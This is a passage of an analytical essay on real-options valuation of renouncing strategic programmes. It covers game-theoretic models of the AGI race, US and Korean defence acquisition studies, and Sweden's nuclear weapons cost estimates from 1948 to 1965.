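*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c.

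The result depends on the gain from accelerating alone:

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both race. If it is less than c, neither country gains by abandoning a shared baseline pace.

Suppose A is 1,000, B is 200 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 200. The table shows one country's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

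| Situation | c = 100 | c = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 600 | 600 |
| The country accelerates alone | 700 | 500 |
| Both accelerate | 500 | 300 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 300 | 100 |

A country can gain 100 by breaking a shared restraint when c is 100, but would lose 100 by doing so when c is 300. The greater danger makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Racing also remains stable, because a country whose rival is already accelerating gets 300 by joining in and only 100 by holding back.

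The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Once the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost c whatever it does, so c cancels out, as D does in Tan's model. The country then gains 200 by accelerating too, at either level of danger. But if the rival is holding back, the country creates the danger by accelerating, so it takes the cost into account. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way. A government therefore needs to judge whether its rival would still stop if the government did.

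Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace that they keep until AGI arrives, with some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is then stable if

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. C is a country's income per round when both hold back, and F its income if it accelerates alone. With c at 100 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, restraint must bring in at least 11 more per round than acceleration. If the chance of AGI is 50%, the necessary difference is 100. An agreement may therefore be much easier to keep while AGI still seems distant.

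Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race in which two firms can observe each other and can change speed, pause or resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the most capable system is ahead of that research. They compare two patterns, racing and pacing. Under pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for either that research or its rival to catch up. Of the two, only racing is stable when the danger is low and only pacing when it is high, while either can be stable at intermediate levels.

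The risk of disaster can lead the firms in this model to slow down, because a leader that pauses makes everyone safer. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. Both firms would then do better by pacing than by racing if racing carried a constant disaster risk above 5% a year. Each might still be tempted to break away, and more so the longer firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress transparency about what firms have built internally. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race at first, but thinks a state that sees its rival close to success may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

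RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* similarly finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make rivalry more dangerous, while accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. These models show that the danger's effect on the race depends on whether rivals can see each other's restraint and respond in time, but none of them measures the actual danger.

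### A state that cannot lead

Most states considering renunciation are not in contention to build the first AGI. Suppose a middle-sized state would receive 5% of the value of a safe system built by one of the leaders. With V at 250 and the other figures as before, its expected gain from a safe system is 10 and its expected loss from catastrophe is 200, for a total of −190. Before counting the cost of a programme, which renouncing saves, this total is the same whether the state renounces or runs a programme that never catches up.

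If a lagging state renounced its programme, the two leaders would probably not change their choices, because neither fears losing to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable system creates danger, so a lagging developer that stops does not change the risk.

Smit and Trigeorgis give a commercial example of such an unequal race. A firm with limited resources can make a large or a small research effort against a stronger rival. If the rival makes a large effort, the weaker firm earns $10 million from a small effort and loses $100 million from a large one. A small effort is also better for the weaker firm if the rival holds back. The weaker firm could therefore renounce the large effort at no cost, and the rival would still make a large effort. But if the weaker firm renounced research altogether, it would forgo the $10 million. Similarly, a middle-sized state might give up frontier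 training runs in return for very little, but ask for much more to give up the smaller programme that lets it use and test AI.

Other states would have little reason to pay for a promise that did not affect the race. A state's promise could affect the race if its money or engineers would make a joint project competitive, or if its firms supply equipment that the leaders need. A state might also reduce the danger by renouncing a programme that would have cut corners on safety to catch up.

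In the example, a state with no such influence would still be 190 better off if neither leader deployed, so it has more reason to help pay for their restraint than to expect payment for its own. If it does renounce, it would do better to ask for assured access to AI and a part in verifying what the leaders do than to ask for compensation based on a race it could not have won.

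## Real options in defence acquisition

Defence ministries regularly invest in technologies that have no market price. They pay for development in stages, often with several companies competing, and judge the result by its military usefulness rather than profit. Researchers, many of them at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, a university for US military officers, have studied these decisions as real options since at least 2002. Their studies show how the method works when the investor is a state.

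### Three designs for one missile

In August 1986 the US Army had three candidate guidance systems for a new anti-tank missile, later named the Javelin. The first missile would follow a laser beam that the gunner kept on the target. The gunner would steer the second through a long optical fibre trailing behind it. The third would use an infrared sensor to find the target by itself after launch. The Army paid three teams $30 million each to build and test their designs, so it spent $90 million for the right to choose the best one.

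Angelis, Ford and Dillard (2013), in *Real Options in Military System Acquisition*, reconstruct this decision 27 years later. The missile earns no revenue, so they measure each design's effectiveness as a weighted average of scores out of ten on nine criteria, such as the missile's weight and how long the gunner stays exposed to enemy fire. They model uncertainty only as a probability that each design fails, and use no volatility. The costs come from Army estimates and an assumed order of 2,000 missiles, but the scores, weights and failure probabilities are illustrative. Dillard had helped to run the programme he was assessing, as an assistant project manager on the Javelin.

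The last row of the table corrects the published option values, for a reason explained below.

| | Laser | Optical fibre | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness score (out of 10) | 5.69 | 5.88 | 6.79 |
| Programme cost ($m) | 180 | 220 | 300 |
| Chance that development succeeds | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Extra cost of fixing a failed design ($m) | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Published value of the option to stop ($m) | 92 | 145 | 234 |
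| Upper limit if the lost missile counts ($m) | 20 | 35 | 54 |

The published option value is the chance of failure multiplied by everything the Army would save by stopping. For the laser design, that is 0.4 × (180 + 50), or 92. This leaves out the value of the missile the Army would have to do without. For the same savings, the calculated value is highest when a design is certain to fail.

If the Army was willing to pay 180 for a working laser missile, the missile must have been worth at least 180 to it. After a failure it could still have obtained the missile for 230, so stopping would have gained it at most 50. The option to stop was therefore worth no more than 0.4 × 50, or 20.

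The published values also leave out the main advantage of testing three designs, which is the greater chance that at least one works. If the designs succeed or fail independently, that chance is 88%, compared with 60% for the laser design alone. Angelis and colleagues point out that the Army's $90 million was just below their figure of $92 million for the laser design. Because their inputs were illustrative, this match is not evidence that the Army paid a sensible price.

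The Army's own analysis of cost and effectiveness at the time favoured the laser, but the board that selected the contractor chose the infrared design because a gunner could fire it and take cover immediately.

### A second supplier of laser glass

*Using Options to Manage Dynamic Uncertainty in Acquisition Projects* (Ceylan and Ford, 2002) describes a valuation that did affect a decision. The National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory project, uses 192 lasers to create the conditions of a thermonuclear explosion on a very small scale. It needed more than 3,000 large pieces of laser glass, made 30 times faster and at a fifth of the cost of the glass for earlier prototypes. In 1994 its managers had to decide whether to pay one company to develop the new process or spend about $12 million more to add a second.

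The managers judged that if a single supplier failed, the project would lose far more than $12 million, so they hired two. They did not estimate a volatility or calculate an exact option value. If failure would have cost the project's entire budget of about $2.25 billion, the second company was worth hiring as long as it lowered the chance of failure by about half a percentage point. If failure would have cost a tenth as much, it had to lower the chance by about five points. Rough estimates were enough because the answer was the same across a wide range of them. In the AI decision tree, by contrast, the answer depended on whether one probability was 0.4 or 0.5.

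Both companies succeeded, and the managers kept both because this gave them more flexibility over prices and production. Ceylan and Ford add that the managers rarely used the word "option", and that there was no evidence they had considered every promising strategy.

### Ten trillion dollars of benefits

Other studies do put a monetary value on military benefits. Olagbemiro, Mun and Shing (2009), in *Application of Real Options Theory to DoD Software Acquisitions*, examine the software network for Future Combat Systems, a US Army modernisation programme. They assume that the network's benefits, less its running costs, would total $10 trillion, roughly two-thirds of the annual output of the US economy at the time. Using a development cost of $163.7 billion, they calculate an NPV of $6.4 trillion. Doubling the development cost would lower the NPV by less than 3%, so the result depends almost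 entirely on the assumed benefits.

Olagbemiro and colleagues had no closely comparable programme from which to estimate volatility. They used data on changing software requirements from the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, and adapted them to the much larger network. A simulation gave a volatility of 0.0866%, which they raised to 0.0947% after comparing their cost estimates with two independent ones.

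The stock market's volatility is about 20%, some 200 times higher than 0.0947%. In McDonald and Siegel's formula, with r and δ both at 4%, a volatility of 0.0947% puts the threshold for building only 0.3% above the cost, so waiting would be worth almost nothing. The percent sign may be a mistake. If the volatility was 9.47%, the threshold would be about 40% above the cost.

Olagbemiro and colleagues also lower the NPV to $5.7 trillion because of volatility. Volatility alone does not change the average outcome, so this reduction seems to reflect higher expected costs. A ministry using the method would need to separate volatility from expected costs, because increases in each usually move the value of the right to build in opposite directions.

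### What it costs to buy the same thing abroad

Another measure of benefit is what the state would pay a foreign supplier. In 2004 South Korea decided to develop an engine and transmission for its K2 tank, although it could have licensed the technology or bought both parts from Germany. Kim, Giachetti and Park (2018), in *Real Options Analysis for Acquisition of New Technology*, value this decision retrospectively. The table uses their estimates for 748 sets, including spares, and leaves out exports and the risk of failure.

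| $ million | Engine | Transmission | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost if developed in Korea | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Unit cost if bought abroad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Saving on 748 sets | 299 | −75 | 224 |
| Development cost | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Net saving | 246 | −122 | 124 |

Kim and colleagues add $75 million for exports, the present value of selling 200 sets in 20 years' time. This figure does not deduct the cost of making the sets, so the profit would be much smaller. They base the number of sets on later exports of a Korean howitzer, which the ministry could not have known about in 2004. Kim and colleagues conclude that options to change course could have reduced the risk of losses. That is plausible, as the engine and transmission considerably delayed the tank, but their use of later information makes it hard to tell which decision a valuation in 2004 would have supported.

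On these figures, Korea would have saved twice as much by developing the engine and buying the transmission. If officials expected similar costs, they were willing to give up about $122 million to have a Korean transmission as well. They had reason to want one, because a dispute in 2000 had shown that a foreign supplier could block Korea's sales. Korea was about to sell howitzers to Turkey when the German engine maker MTU said it could not approve the export of the engines, though the dispute was eventually settled.

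A ministry could use past decisions like this one to estimate what the state will pay for independence. The estimate would be rough, because Korea also hoped to gain exports and skills, and governments sometimes pay more for domestic products simply to protect jobs.

### Whether governments stop

Staged valuations usually assume that the government will stop a programme when stopping is the better choice. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that organisations do this reliably. Paying in instalments limits losses only if someone can end the payments. Otherwise the organisation has only spread the cost over time and has no option to value.

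The owner of a share option can see the share price but cannot influence it, and the option expires on a fixed date. A development team, by contrast, influences its own results and often has no final deadline. It cannot prove that a technology is hopeless, because a failed test shows only that the design did not work with the time and money available, and the team can always propose another approach or another use.

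People within an organisation also have different reasons to continue a project. An executive with many projects loses little by giving one up, but the managers of that project may have staked their careers on it. According to Adner and Levinthal, staff at one firm called a group of projects marked for closure "death row", yet these projects kept getting reprieves.

Adner and Levinthal propose fixing in advance what a project may attempt, how long it has and what counts as failure, but the organisation may then waste useful discoveries that fall outside the plan. They therefore think real options suit well-defined investments, such as a factory abroad, better than open-ended research. By that test, real options are poorly suited to a frontier AI programme.

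McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also change a project's size or purpose, and what it learns may make the original definition of failure obsolete. They blame the failure to stop projects on bad management and list ways to prevent it, including public spending limits and having different people start and evaluate projects. They cite a study of the troubled baggage system at Denver airport, where reassessing the investment was only part of how managers changed course.

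Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics were treating a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. Rules that make a project easy to stop also make it harder to follow up an unexpected discovery. If a ministry's valuation assumes that a programme will be stopped when it will not be, the result is too high, whether the fault lies with the theory or with the managers.

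Another reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), defends the method for ordinary firms. It argues that organisations are likely to persist with failing projects mainly when they are regulated or not run for profit. If that is right, governments are among the most likely to persist, which is a reason for them to use the method with caution. A ministry does not go bankrupt if it continues a programme too long, and a minister who cancels one has to explain the money already spent.

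Continuing a programme can sometimes be rational, however. Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) suggest that some projects that appear to have continued irrationally may have had option value that an NPV calculation missed. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) also describes a rational form of escalation when costs are already sunk. If a programme needs another 50 to produce something worth 60, finishing it makes sense even if the state has already spent 100 and should never have started.

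### Programmes that continued and programmes that ended

The Javelin's later history shows how hard it is to identify the right moment to stop. About 18 months into full development, the infrared sensors and other parts developed serious problems. The planned cost of this phase rose from $298 million to $443 million, and its planned length from 36 months to 54. The increase required a report to Congress under the Nunn–McCurdy law, which covers major cost overruns in weapons programmes. The Army gave the programme a new budget and schedule, which it largely met. By 2013, US forces had fired more than 1,000 Javelins in Iraq and Afghanistan, with a reliability of nearly 98%.

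A strict rule to stop at the first large overrun would have deprived the Army of a successful weapon. But the researchers who chose this example knew that the missile worked, and a failed missile might have had a very similar history up to the overrun.

Governments often shrink a programme instead of ending it. Figures that Olagbemiro and colleagues compiled from US audit reports show that by 2007 the planned number of F-22 fighters had fallen 72%, from 648 to 181, while planned spending had fallen only 19%, from $81.1 billion to $65.4 billion. Much of the cost of a new aircraft is for design, which the state pays for however few it buys. Assuming savings in proportion to the cut would therefore greatly overstate the value of the option to shrink.

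The US Army cancelled its Comanche helicopter in 2004, after about two decades and roughly $7 billion. The Defense Department cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, after its estimated cost had risen from $92 billion to $163.7 billion. In both cases the government used its option to stop only after spending a great deal. A handful of well-known programmes is too few to estimate how often governments stop, or how late. A ministry could get a better estimate from its own records by counting how many of its programmes missed their targets and how many of those it then ended.

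### The value of an unreliable option to stop

The AI tree shows how much this matters. The right to start was worth 2.5 to a state certain to stop in the bad case, and −5 to one bound to build. If s is the chance that the government would actually stop, starting is worth

7.5s − 5

which is positive only if s is above two-thirds. A state that would stop half the time expects to lose 1.25 by starting, although its ministry may still report a value of 2.5.

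This covers only the last decision in the tree, which also assumes that the programme ends if the frontier training run fails. A real team would probably ask for another attempt. Suppose a second run costs 30 and has a 20% chance of success. Success is worth 110, so the run returns 22 on average, a loss of 8. If the government always agrees to one such run, the value of the right to start the programme falls from 2.5 to 0.5. If it always agrees to two, starting the programme loses 1.1 on average.

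A second attempt is worth funding if its chance of success is above about 27%. If the first failure taught the team enough to raise that chance to 40%, another attempt would yield a net 14 on average, and a rule that ended the programme after one failure would forgo that gain. A government therefore needs an independent assessor who can tell a 20% chance from a 40% one, because the team knows the most about the technology but also has the strongest reason to be optimistic.

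### From choosing a weapon to giving one up

These defence studies compare ways to acquire a capability, all of which leave the state free to try again. Mun and Housel (2016), in *Flexible and Adaptable Ship Options*, consider destroyers that the US Navy could refit with new weapons or extra electrical power without rebuilding them. They propose a valuation method for use before the Navy decides, and list eight kinds of option in US defence, including deferral, expansion and abandonment. Abandonment is the closest to renunciation, but a navy that abandons a project can start another the following year, whereas a state that has signed a binding treaty must first withdraw from it.

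Some of the measures of benefit also suit renunciation better than others. The Javelin scores rank three missiles, but they cannot be used to work out what the Army would need in return for having none. To value renunciation, a ministry has to compare having the capability with not having it, in terms that other states could use to compensate it. The Korean method does this when a foreign substitute exists. For AI, the ministry could estimate the cost of buying access to foreign models for as long as the treaty lasted, then add its own judgement of what independence from the supplier is worth.

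The evidence on stopping defence programmes applies most directly to renunciation, and it can overturn the rule that giving up an option never benefits its holder. A government that starts the AI programme because its ministry values the option at 2.5, and then builds regardless of what it learns, would have done better to renounce the programme without compensation. A state that asks for compensation based on its freedom to stop should first check whether it has stopped similar programmes before.

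## Sweden's nuclear weapons cost studies, 1948–1965

Sweden considered building nuclear weapons for more than twenty years before renouncing them, and its researchers estimated the cost several times. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) traces these estimates through the declassified files of FOA, the Swedish National Defence Research Institute. FOA wrote for people who still had to decide whether to build the weapons, whereas researchers valued the Javelin and the Korean tank after the outcomes of those programmes were known.

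Sweden belonged to no military alliance, and its armed forces asked FOA for a report on the atomic bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran FOA's chemistry department, suggested that Sweden develop civilian reactors first and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civilian nuclear power. In a later report on the company, Jonter lists eight studies it made for FOA on which reactor could best supply a weapons programme.

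Under Ljunggren's plan, keeping the option to build a bomb looked cheap because Sweden wanted nuclear power anyway. FOA argued in its 1955 study that most of the money, experience and plant would still be useful to the civilian programme if Sweden decided against the bomb. In the AI decision tree, a state that could resell its data centres had a similar advantage.

### The estimates

The table gives the main figures from Jonter's report, which he does not adjust for inflation. FOA or researchers working for it produced the estimates up to 1958, and military planners who relied on FOA's work produced the later ones. The 1965 total explicitly includes the aircraft or missiles that would carry the weapons.

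| Year | Planned output | Cost (million kronor) | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5–10 weapons a year | 450 in total, or about 50 a year | 1956 or later |
| 1953 | 1–3 a year | 240, plus 26 a year | First reactor ready in 1960 |
| 1953 | 3–5 a year | 378, plus 41 a year | Second reactor ready in 1963 |
| 1955 | 3 a year | 250, plus 30 a year | 1963–65 |
| 1955 | 5 a year | 350, plus 45 a year | 1963–65 |
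| 1957 | Not given in weapons | No total given | First weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 |
| 1958 | Research towards a prototype | 120, for research only | Prototype in 1966 |
| 1962 | 100 in total | 1,115–1,988 | 1972 |
| 1963 | Similar to 1965 | 2,200 | 7 years after a decision |
| 1965 | 100 in total | 1,950 | 5.5 years after a decision |

Jonter gives the 1948 cost estimate as 450 million kronor in one place and 50 million a year in another. The two figures agree if the spending lasted nine years. The 450 million excluded a build-up period of three to four years.

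The cost estimates changed less than one might expect. At the 1955 rates, 100 weapons would have taken 20 years and cost 1,250 million, within the range of the 1962 estimates. Most of that range came from choices the government had not yet made. The cheapest plan used a reactor built only for weapons, with aircraft to deliver them, while the most expensive used a civilian reactor and added missiles and submarines. The fall from 2,200 to 1,950 million between 1963 and 1965 was largely due to accounting, because the earlier figure seems to have included interest and loan repayments.

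A volatility for the exercise price calculated from these revisions would be misleading. The change in the investment cost of the larger programme between 1953 and 1955 implies about 5% a year, but the planned outputs in those two years were not quite the same. The change between 1963 and 1965 implies about 9% a year, but it came from a change in bookkeeping, which is not evidence of risk. A total can also remain stable despite large errors in its parts. Between May 1953 and April 1954, FOA raised its estimate of the uranium needed to start one version of the programme from at most 40 tons to at least 100.

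### A date that kept moving

The estimated dates slipped much more than the estimated costs. In 1948 FOA thought a first weapon was at least eight years away. In 1955 it estimated eight to ten years, or possibly two fewer at a faster pace. In 1962 a working group advising the Supreme Commander, the head of the armed forces, estimated ten years. In 1965 planners still estimated five and a half years, so seventeen years of research had brought the weapon only about two and a half years closer.

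The early schedules were best-case estimates. In setting its 1948 date, FOA assumed that Sweden would find enough staff and materials and finish its reactors on time. Later planners also repeatedly changed their choice of reactor. In January 1958 AB Atomenergi recommended a reactor built only for weapons. In a 1961 draft, the military considered that too expensive and preferred to adapt Ågesta, a civilian reactor near Stockholm. The 1962 group rejected Ågesta in favour of Marviken, a larger civilian plant that was not yet finished, and the 1965 estimate was again based on a reactor for weapons only.

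The 1962 working group expected the first weapon in 1972, six years later than earlier plans had. Much of the delay came from the link with civilian power, which was supposed to make the option cheap. A weapons programme needed a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, but the group did not expect the civilian programme to need one before 1975. The weapons programme also needed heavy water, a reactor material, supplied without foreign inspection. The group thought Sweden could limit the delay to two or three years by ordering the heavy water almost at once.

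Waiting brought some useful information at no cost. The United States released previously secret material at a conference in Geneva in 1955, which helped FOA revise its estimates. In 1958 FOA was planning experiments with AB Atomenergi when a second Geneva conference supplied the results it needed. In Pindyck's distinction, this is knowledge a firm can gain without building anything. Sweden could not learn this way whether its own plants would be ready on time.

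### The decision of 1958

The Supreme Commander publicly recommended nuclear weapons in 1954, and the governing Social Democrats soon divided over the question. In February 1956 Tage Erlander, the prime minister, persuaded his party's board to postpone a decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements and that a Swedish bomb could complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). Both were reasons to expect that waiting would bring information that would improve the decision.

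By July 1958 FOA had prepared two research programmes for parliament to choose between. The device programme would have worked towards a Swedish weapon, employing 395 staff and costing about 120 million kronor from 1959 to 1965. The protection programme would study how to defend the country against other states' weapons, employing 283 staff and costing about 100 million. Parliament chose protection. The government argued that if the international situation worsened and Sweden later wanted a bomb, it would not have lost much time. This policy became known as freedom of action.

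The decision resembles the purchase of an option. Sweden paid a limited sum for research and kept the right to start a much more expensive programme later, once it had seen how the technology and the disarmament talks developed. To exercise the option, Sweden would have had to pay for reactors, a separation plant and the weapons themselves. The option had no fixed expiry date, but a Social Democratic committee concluded in December 1959 that the decision on design research could wait until 1963 and that the government would keep full freedom of action until then.

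The later estimates roughly test the claim that Sweden would lose little time by waiting. FOA's device programme needed about seven years from a decision in July 1959 to a prototype in 1966. In 1965 the planners expected five and a half years from a decision to production. Six years of waiting had shortened the remaining work by about a year and a half, so Sweden had lost about four and a half years. Some of that loss might have occurred anyway, since a programme started in 1959 could have run into the same shortages of materials and plants.

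### What the option cost

By choosing the smaller programme, Sweden saved the 20 million kronor difference between the two budgets and the time of 112 staff, but gave up earlier progress towards a weapon. The 20 million was therefore a saving, not the price of the option. The 120 million for the device programme covered only a research stage, not the cost of a bomb. The 1955 study had put the investment for even three weapons a year at 250 million.

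The price of the option is the cost of the protection programme minus the cost of the research Sweden would have needed if it had renounced nuclear weapons for good in 1958. A country without nuclear weapons still needs shelters, radiation instruments and some knowledge of what an enemy's weapons can do, so only the additional research that kept a Swedish weapon possible should be counted. FOA's files, as Jonter describes them, do not separate this research from the rest.

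After Sweden renounced the bomb, FOA ended its design work but continued to study protection. The nuclear protection department's share of FOA's budget fell by about a third, from 22% in 1968/69 to 15% by January 1972. This is a crude guide to how much of the protection research had served the option. If about a third of the 1958 protection programme had also served it, the direct cost was around 32 million kronor. This estimate could be well off, because FOA had already begun to cut nuclear research in the mid-1960s and its total budget was also changing.

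The civilian programme also had a hidden cost. Sweden had chosen reactors that could run on its own uranium, partly so that it could use them for weapons. This choice became expensive when the United States began to sell enriched uranium cheaply at the end of the 1950s. The extra cost of continuing with Swedish fuel would have been part of the cost of freedom of action, but it would have appeared in the energy budget. The 1962 group accepted that gradual preparation for weapons might mean using the civilian programme more than was economical.

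In May 1965, seven years after the vote, the defence chiefs proposed to improve Sweden's option to build nuclear weapons. Sweden would build some facilities in advance and store raw materials, so that it could produce weapons sooner after a decision. This would have cost 50 million kronor, or about 2.6% of the estimated cost of the full programme. Jonter does not report how many months it would have saved, and without that number nobody could judge whether it was worth the money.

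### Whether protection research hid weapons research

The cost of the option also depends on how FOA spent its money. The 1958 bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons. A stricter government directive of May 1960 banned research meant to produce technical and economic information for making and testing such weapons. But a government that might later choose to build the weapons would need this information.

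In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson claimed that a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers had prepared a bomb in secret and misled parliament. He thought that by 1965 Sweden was six months from having one. In response, the government appointed Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer at the defence ministry, to lead an inquiry with full access to FOA's archive. Forssberg reported in 1987 that FOA had always stayed within its limits. He accepted that preserving the freedom to build was an important secondary motive for the research, but held that parliament had agreed to some design work.

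Jonter disagrees with both of them. He accepts that parliament never banned everything that could help build a weapon, and he points out that in 1965 Sweden still lacked a separation plant and enough uninspected material. But he concludes that FOA went beyond the directive on a few occasions. His best example is a set of detailed studies of plutonium production, including costs and staff numbers, that FOA requested from AB Atomenergi in September 1959. The company finished one report in late April 1960, a week before the directive, and others in the following months.

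Jonter also considers two defences of FOA. The studies may have been for the Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind, or the directive may have banned research while still allowing FOA to supply information it already had. He replies that a limit would have had little purpose if FOA could avoid it by working for a different client. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped declassify the files, read the report before publication and disagreed, particularly with its treatment of protection research. Jonter records the disagreement in his acknowledgements but does not give Fröman's reasons.

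The dispute is mainly about whether FOA obeyed its instructions. Forssberg and Jonter agree that its research helped to keep a Swedish weapon possible, which matters most for valuing the option. By 2019 Jonter was describing protection research more bluntly as a cover for technical preparations. The label had a political drawback, since a member of parliament who took it literally could not have known that the budget was also paying for an option. The parliamentary defence committee could see the secret papers, but most members of parliament never saw them.

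### Why Sweden let the option lapse

Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons plans in two stages. In the budget for 1966, the government rejected FOA's plan for the preparations that the defence chiefs wanted. FOA had asked for 6 million kronor and received 3 million, which was for other kinds of defence research. Jonter regards this as the point when Sweden abandoned its weapons plans in practice. Sweden formally renounced nuclear weapons by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 and ratifying it in January 1970.

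Writers differ on how much cost influenced Sweden's decision to give up nuclear weapons. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons together. But the 1962 group calculated that 100 weapons would take 5% of the defence budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7% over a longer period. The group wanted the weapons, so it had a reason to make them look affordable. Even so, if its 5% was for the cheapest plan, the 2,200 million estimated in 1963 would have been only about 10% of the defence budget.

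The cost studies estimated the total cost of a Swedish nuclear weapons programme but did not show which other forces Sweden would lose to pay for it. Those losses divided the services, so even a programme the country could afford could meet opposition within the military. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money at their expense, while the air force worried that the weapons would take money from its new fighter aircraft. By 1965 the Supreme Commander no longer pressed for a bomb and asked only for funds to continue the research.

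Politics probably mattered more than the total cost. Erlander first supported the bomb, began to doubt it in 1957, and by 1961 thought it would make Sweden more vulnerable. Östen Undén, his foreign minister, feared it could provoke a Soviet attack. In 1957, 40% of the public supported a Swedish bomb and 36% opposed it, but by 1965, 17% supported it and 69% opposed it. Jonter (2020) argues in *スウェーデンと原爆*, a paper in Japanese on Sweden's turn towards disarmament, that the slow, complicated link with civilian nuclear power gave opponents time to organise.

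This differs from waiting in McDonald and Siegel's model, where the holder's aims stay the same and only the value of the project changes. Delay also had a value for Erlander unrelated to the bomb, since it let both sides of his party accept the same policy. A government that waits for this reason may not plan to use what it learns. However, Swedish leaders did change their minds about whether nuclear weapons made the country safer, and waiting is partly meant to improve such judgements.

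American policy made a Swedish bomb both harder to build and less necessary. The United States required buyers of its enriched uranium to promise not to use it for weapons, so a civilian programme that bought it could no longer share its reactors with the military. By offering cheap fuel on these terms, the United States in effect raised Sweden's exercise price. In January 1963 Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Swedish researcher that the low price had no political purpose. Jonter left open in 2001 whether it had one, but by 2019 he was presenting the price cut as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons.

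Sweden also relied on American missile technology, which gave the United States further influence. A US policy paper of 1960 stated that the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Wennstrom, in *The Spectator*, describes this protection as an American promise and lists it among the reasons for giving up the bomb. Jonter finds no evidence that the United States ever told the Swedish government of its intention, although Swedish commanders seem to have assumed they could count on American help. Belief in foreign protection would have reduced the value of a Swedish bomb even without a promise.

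Sweden had in practice decided against nuclear weapons by 1966, so the 1968 treaty cannot explain the decision, but the talks that led to the treaty may have contributed. In February 1962 Sweden offered to join a nuclear-free zone covering as much of Europe as possible if the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing. It was offering to renounce nuclear weapons in return for restraint by others, while its right to build them still had some credibility. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, includes stronger international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons among the causes, along with public opposition, American policy and the conflict with civilian nuclear power.

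The total cost of the programme was probably not decisive, since support for the bomb collapsed between 1963 and 1965, when estimates of cost and time were both falling. Cost mattered more through competition between the services and the loss of reactors that the military could share. In the decision tree for an AI programme, the price of renunciation rose after each technical success. Swedish researchers also made progress, but the country's leaders came to see less benefit in the weapon, so by 1968 Sweden was giving up a right that it valued much less than ten years earlier.

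Cole calls the decision more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, because Sweden kept the ability to build a weapon. Jonter thinks that in 1965 Sweden could probably have produced its first within two years if its leaders had been determined to, but the planners estimated five and a half. The treaty allows members to leave, but a right to resume would have been worth much less if building a weapon took five and a half years rather than two.

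### What the studies left out

In Jonter's account, none of the studies gives a probability that the programme would succeed, or that Sweden would ever want to build the weapons. The studies attach conditions to their dates but give almost no estimate of how likely those conditions were. The 1962 group considered benefits and risks, and thought the weapons would strengthen Sweden's negotiating position. But it gave the benefits no monetary value, so its cost estimates could not show whether the programme was worthwhile.

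Government officials argued that Sweden could wait, but Jonter reports no attempt to calculate what waiting was worth or how much the country should pay for it. The 1955 study also did not estimate how much Sweden could recover by converting the plants to civilian use, although the possibility of conversion was one of its main arguments for the plutonium route.

The 1965 estimate put the cost of Swedish nuclear weapons at 1,950 million kronor. Suppose they would have been worth 3,000 million, a figure invented for illustration, if a serious threat developed, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of such a threat was one in four, building at once would have lost an expected 1,200 million. Waiting, and building only if the threat appeared, would have gained an expected 262 million or so, before the cost of the research. If the chance was one in twenty, the option to wait would have been worth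 about 52 million, hardly more than the 50 million that the defence chiefs wanted to spend on readiness.

These figures are valid only if the weapons would have been ready in time. With a delay of five and a half years, the option would have been useful only against threats that Sweden could foresee that far ahead. If half of all serious threats would have developed faster, the 262 million falls to 131 million. The defence chiefs wanted to store materials because they understood that the delay was a problem, but the studies never compared the time needed to build the weapons with the warning that Sweden could expect.

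## Switzerland's cost studies and its delayed ratification

Switzerland, also neutral, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty fifteen months after Sweden and ratified it seven years after Sweden did. The fullest official account is *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996) by Stüssi-Lauterburg, the government's senior military historian, who drew on internal government files for the later years.

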